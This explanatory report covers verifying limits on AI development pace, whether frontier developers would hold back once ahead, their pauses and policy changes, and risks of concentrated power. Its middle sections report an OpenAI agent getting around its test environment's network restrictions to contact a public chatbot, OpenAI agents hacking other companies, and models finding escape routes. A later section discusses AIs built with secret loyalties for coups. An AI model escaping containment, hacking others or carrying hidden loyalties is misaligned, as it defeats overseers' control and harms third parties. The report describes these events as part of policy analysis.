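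Deciding which work counts as capability work is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and customers. In doubtful cases, they would count a job as capability work, so some useful safety research would use up part of the capability allowance.

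A waiting period takes less judgement to check. The checker has to know when training ended and when the new model first did research, and Dean and Larsen think the same job logs could show this. A waiting period has loopholes and causes only a limited delay. But for a first agreement, a rule that evaluators can check within days may be more useful than a stricter one whose violations they would discover months later.

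### Checks at home and checks abroad

| | In place | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Among American companies | Evaluators at Anthropic; some voluntary figures; California's whistleblower protection | Evaluators at every frontier company; audited compute reports; federal incident reporting |
| Between the United States and China | Espionage and satellites; an agreed channel for reporting incidents | Metering and chip mechanisms; inspections; a fully verifiable data centre |

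American companies could probably check each other with little new technology. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough, because a court can demand a company's records and punish executives who lie. Dean and Larsen want the compute reports to go into financial disclosures, where companies are liable for false statements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. An evaluator or regulator could collect such figures from every company and report only whether each had kept to the limit, so rivals would not have to exchange commercial secrets.

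The law doesn't yet require much of this. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose that its agents had hacked other companies. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on the risks of models in internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The White House Accord's outside auditors could also help, but the Accord sets no limit on pace for them to check.

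China and the United States can't rely on the same courts, and neither is likely to give the other's evaluators free access to its best models. IFP expects that, with today's technology, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. A shutdown is easier to verify than a slowdown, because an idle data centre gives off little heat, while a busy one could be either training a model or serving customers. IFP therefore warns that "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing".

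To avoid that, IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build test clusters and then a complete verifiable data centre. The defence research agency DARPA would fund prototypes, as its predecessor did for verifying the 1963 nuclear test ban. In one proposed competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. IFP wants governments to have the tools ready if AI research crosses a dangerous threshold, but isn't asking for a slowdown now.

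There may not be much time to build the verification equipment. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If a deal with China has to be made before the equipment is ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

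## Whether a developer would hold back once ahead

Evaluators can report whether a developer has stopped, but the developer still has to decide to stop. A company with a long lead can spend time on safety with the least risk of being overtaken, but by then winning may also look close and very valuable. No company has yet had a lead as long as the more ambitious safety plans assume, so the evidence is limited to what developers have promised and what they did when holding back meant giving something up.

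### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the commitment because it worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

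In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Anthropic might now qualify, since its models rank first, its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and some forecasters expect AI to beat top experts at nearly everything within two years. But OpenAI could deny that Anthropic shares its values, is close to AGI, or is ahead, and the charter doesn't appoint anyone outside OpenAI to decide. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it wouldn't require OpenAI to slow down if it were far ahead.

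OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and its current status is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) neither repeats nor withdraws it. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman anticipates periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems together before OpenAI goes further, but does not say what would trigger one.

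In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited the clause as one way its structure kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025. The cap probably mattered more, because it limited what shareholders could gain from winning.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this first version already let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example to stop a reckless bad actor. In 2024 the company widened the exception to cover cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.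 OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which requires OpenAI to announce publicly if it relaxes its requirements.

Such clauses have a reasonable basis, since one company's safeguards achieve less when the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But each developer judges its rivals' safeguards for itself. If two developers have such clauses and one relaxes its safeguards, the other has grounds to do the same.

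In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its reason, given in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

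Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise it, though he admits that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They point out that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also think that a real pause would have been a credible warning, but that a report admitting to high risk would not be.

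Karnofsky's defence is fair, but it makes the original promise weaker evidence that a developer would hold back. Anthropic withdrew the commitment when it looked likely to become burdensome, before it had ever required a pause.

### The promise that covers a leader

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

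A highly capable model is roughly one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that such a model may be near, although METR's baseline is later than 2018–2024. The condition about competitors is much further from being met, because OpenAI is close behind.

The wording also makes a delay harder to start than to end. Suppose Anthropic thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be six months ahead. That is probably not "clear evidence", so the policy wouldn't require a delay. But Anthropic could end a delay already under way if it no longer believed that its lead was significant.

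Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. But if the race is close and one competitor is careless, neither promise requires a delay. Many people would say that describes the present race. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

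### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than its charter of whether it would hold back once ahead. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company slowed work on its Astra model in early August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited both the evidence about Astra and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so customers didn't wait long.

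On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions of its test environment and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's other services continued as usual. OpenAI abandoned the training run that produced the escape and planned to start a new one.

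This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During it, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new offline training environments and the escape routes its own models had found when it set them to attack the defences.

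The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the abandoned run presumably wasted a lot of compute. OpenAI was willing to stop work after an accident, but an uncontained model also threatens the company that owns it, so a developer that cared only about its own interests might have done the same. Anthropic also paused some training over the summer, and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' pacing letter for both companies' pauses. One popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time the companies would act before they lost control, which would be closer to what a developer with a long lead would have to do.

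### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. The clearest loss of revenue came in February, when the company refused to let the US military use its AI without restrictions. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed a military contract on 28 February, and Desmarais notes that some users then left ChatGPT for Claude. Anthropic showed that it would defy a powerful customer on principle, but the dispute was about how the military would use its models and didn't require the company to slow its research.

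Anthropic gave up much of its commercial lead, but probably little of its research lead, when it held back the Mythos-class models this spring. In November, Amodei described "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The internal delay is stronger evidence of willingness to hold back, because limiting employees' use of a frontier model can slow work on its successor.

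The six-week delay in training the next model also slows research directly. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if safety work was going badly in January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The staff moving from model-building teams to safety and security include several senior leaders.

### Costs that count as evidence

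An action is good evidence of restraint if a developer that didn't intend to hold back would have been unlikely to take it. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would hold back once ahead. If 90 per cent of companies that would hold back publish a pledge, and 80 per cent of the others do too, a pledge raises that estimate only to 53 per cent. Suppose instead that half of the companies that would hold back would give up several months of a lead without a promise from rivals, compared with a tenth of the others. Seeing a company do that would raise the estimate to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but pledges are so easy to make that the real figures probably follow a similar pattern.

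| Commitment or action | Cost so far | Value as evidence of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | None visible | Very little |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023–2026 | Better safeguards, but no pause | Little |
| OpenAI's pauses | About 25 days of some work and an abandoned training run | Some, for restraint after accidents |
| Anthropic's refusal of military terms | Government business | Strong on principle, weak on pace |
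| Anthropic's delay of Mythos-class models | Much of a commercial lead | Strong on releases, weaker on research |
| Anthropic's November delay and staff moves | At least six weeks, if completed, and over 100 staff | The best so far on research speed |

Even the last row only covers a delay of weeks. A company that gives up six weeks when competing for customers may behave differently when six months could decide who controls superintelligence.

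### Pressure on a leader

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Shareholders in both companies can still sell, and employees with shares lose money when the price falls. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, points out that Amodei also has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success.

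Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the November delay, so investors didn't punish it for a short pause. A six-month pause would be harder to finance. A company that stopped releasing better models would have to pay for its compute deals by selling its ageing models at falling prices, while customers could switch to a rival's newer model.

Employees can push for restraint. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But they can also protect a chief executive from the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him, including Toner, left the board.

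A leading developer would also become less sure of its lead the longer it paused. It might start with a good estimate of what its rivals had, but after three months they could have unreleased models it knew nothing about. US officials would add to the worry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause", and warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

### "Not a safe AI company"

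On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety issued a statement declaring that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February policy change. Over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

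Anthropic defends building frontier AI by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He writes, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." That promise sets no fixed condition for stopping, and the person deciding would be surrounded by colleagues and investors with reasons to keep going.

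The statement's standard for Anthropic is whether its work is safe, while Anthropic mostly argues that the world is safer with the company than without it. Both could be right, because a company could be more careful than every rival and still be building something it can't control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That supports the statement's judgement of the danger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should quit.

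The signatories' argument is less convincing if they take the February change to mean that Anthropic won't hold back, because the company has accepted its largest delays since then. But Anthropic's defence works only if those delays grow as the danger does, and a six-week delay is short for a company that thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

### Power in one company

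A developer could spend a long lead on safety and still end up with too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle.

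"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AIs that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that appear to serve everyone, and these could persist as the AIs helped to train their successors. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The head of a company far ahead of its rivals would be well placed to build in secret loyalties or keep exclusive access, especially if the military used the company's models. A head of state who controlled the leading developer would also command an army.

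Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AIs not to assist coups, to let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They want governments to require such measures and to avoid relying on a single AI supplier. Sharing capabilities makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also creates more places a dangerous model can leak from.

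Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls meant to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules. Anthropic's own plan is less strict. The company would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

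Leaders could also give power to the AI itself. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta both argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

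The distinction is clear for a car but less clear inside a leading AI company. Deciding whether the next model is safe enough to train is a task, but the decision could affect everyone. If an AI made it, the people who trained that AI would still have shaped the outcome, and outsiders might not know how.

### Who could stop a leader

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Since April the trust has also had the power to demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The trust's main power is to replace directors, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed how hard it is for a board to use its formal powers when employees and investors side with the chief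 executive.

Government officials can restrain a developer in ways its board can't. In June, for example, the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, but New York legislator Alex Bores accuses the company of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Government oversight also gives officials more influence over the leading developer, so courts and legislatures would need to be able to check those officials.

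Benefit-sharing would reduce the reward for winning. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 20. If sharing changed those figures to 60 and 40, the gain from winning rather than losing would fall from 80 points to 20. This would weaken greed as a motive, but not a desire for power or a sincere belief that everyone else was less safe. OpenAI's cap on returns shows that owners may renegotiate such a promise before it costs them much.

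A law is harder for a company to revise, and it can also bind rivals, which would address Anthropic's main reason for the February change. Existing law does only a little of this. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. Developers can change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so SB 53 doesn't make its *Responsible Scaling Policy* legally binding.

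A law could give governments the power to block dangerous models, which Amodei supports. It could also turn the promise Anthropic now makes about its own lead into a requirement for every company. Evaluators with access to several companies would decide when one was significantly ahead, and that company would then have to delay until it could show that its next model was safe. Legislators would have to pass such a law before any lead became decisive, while the leader still depended on courts, customers and chip suppliers that could make it comply.
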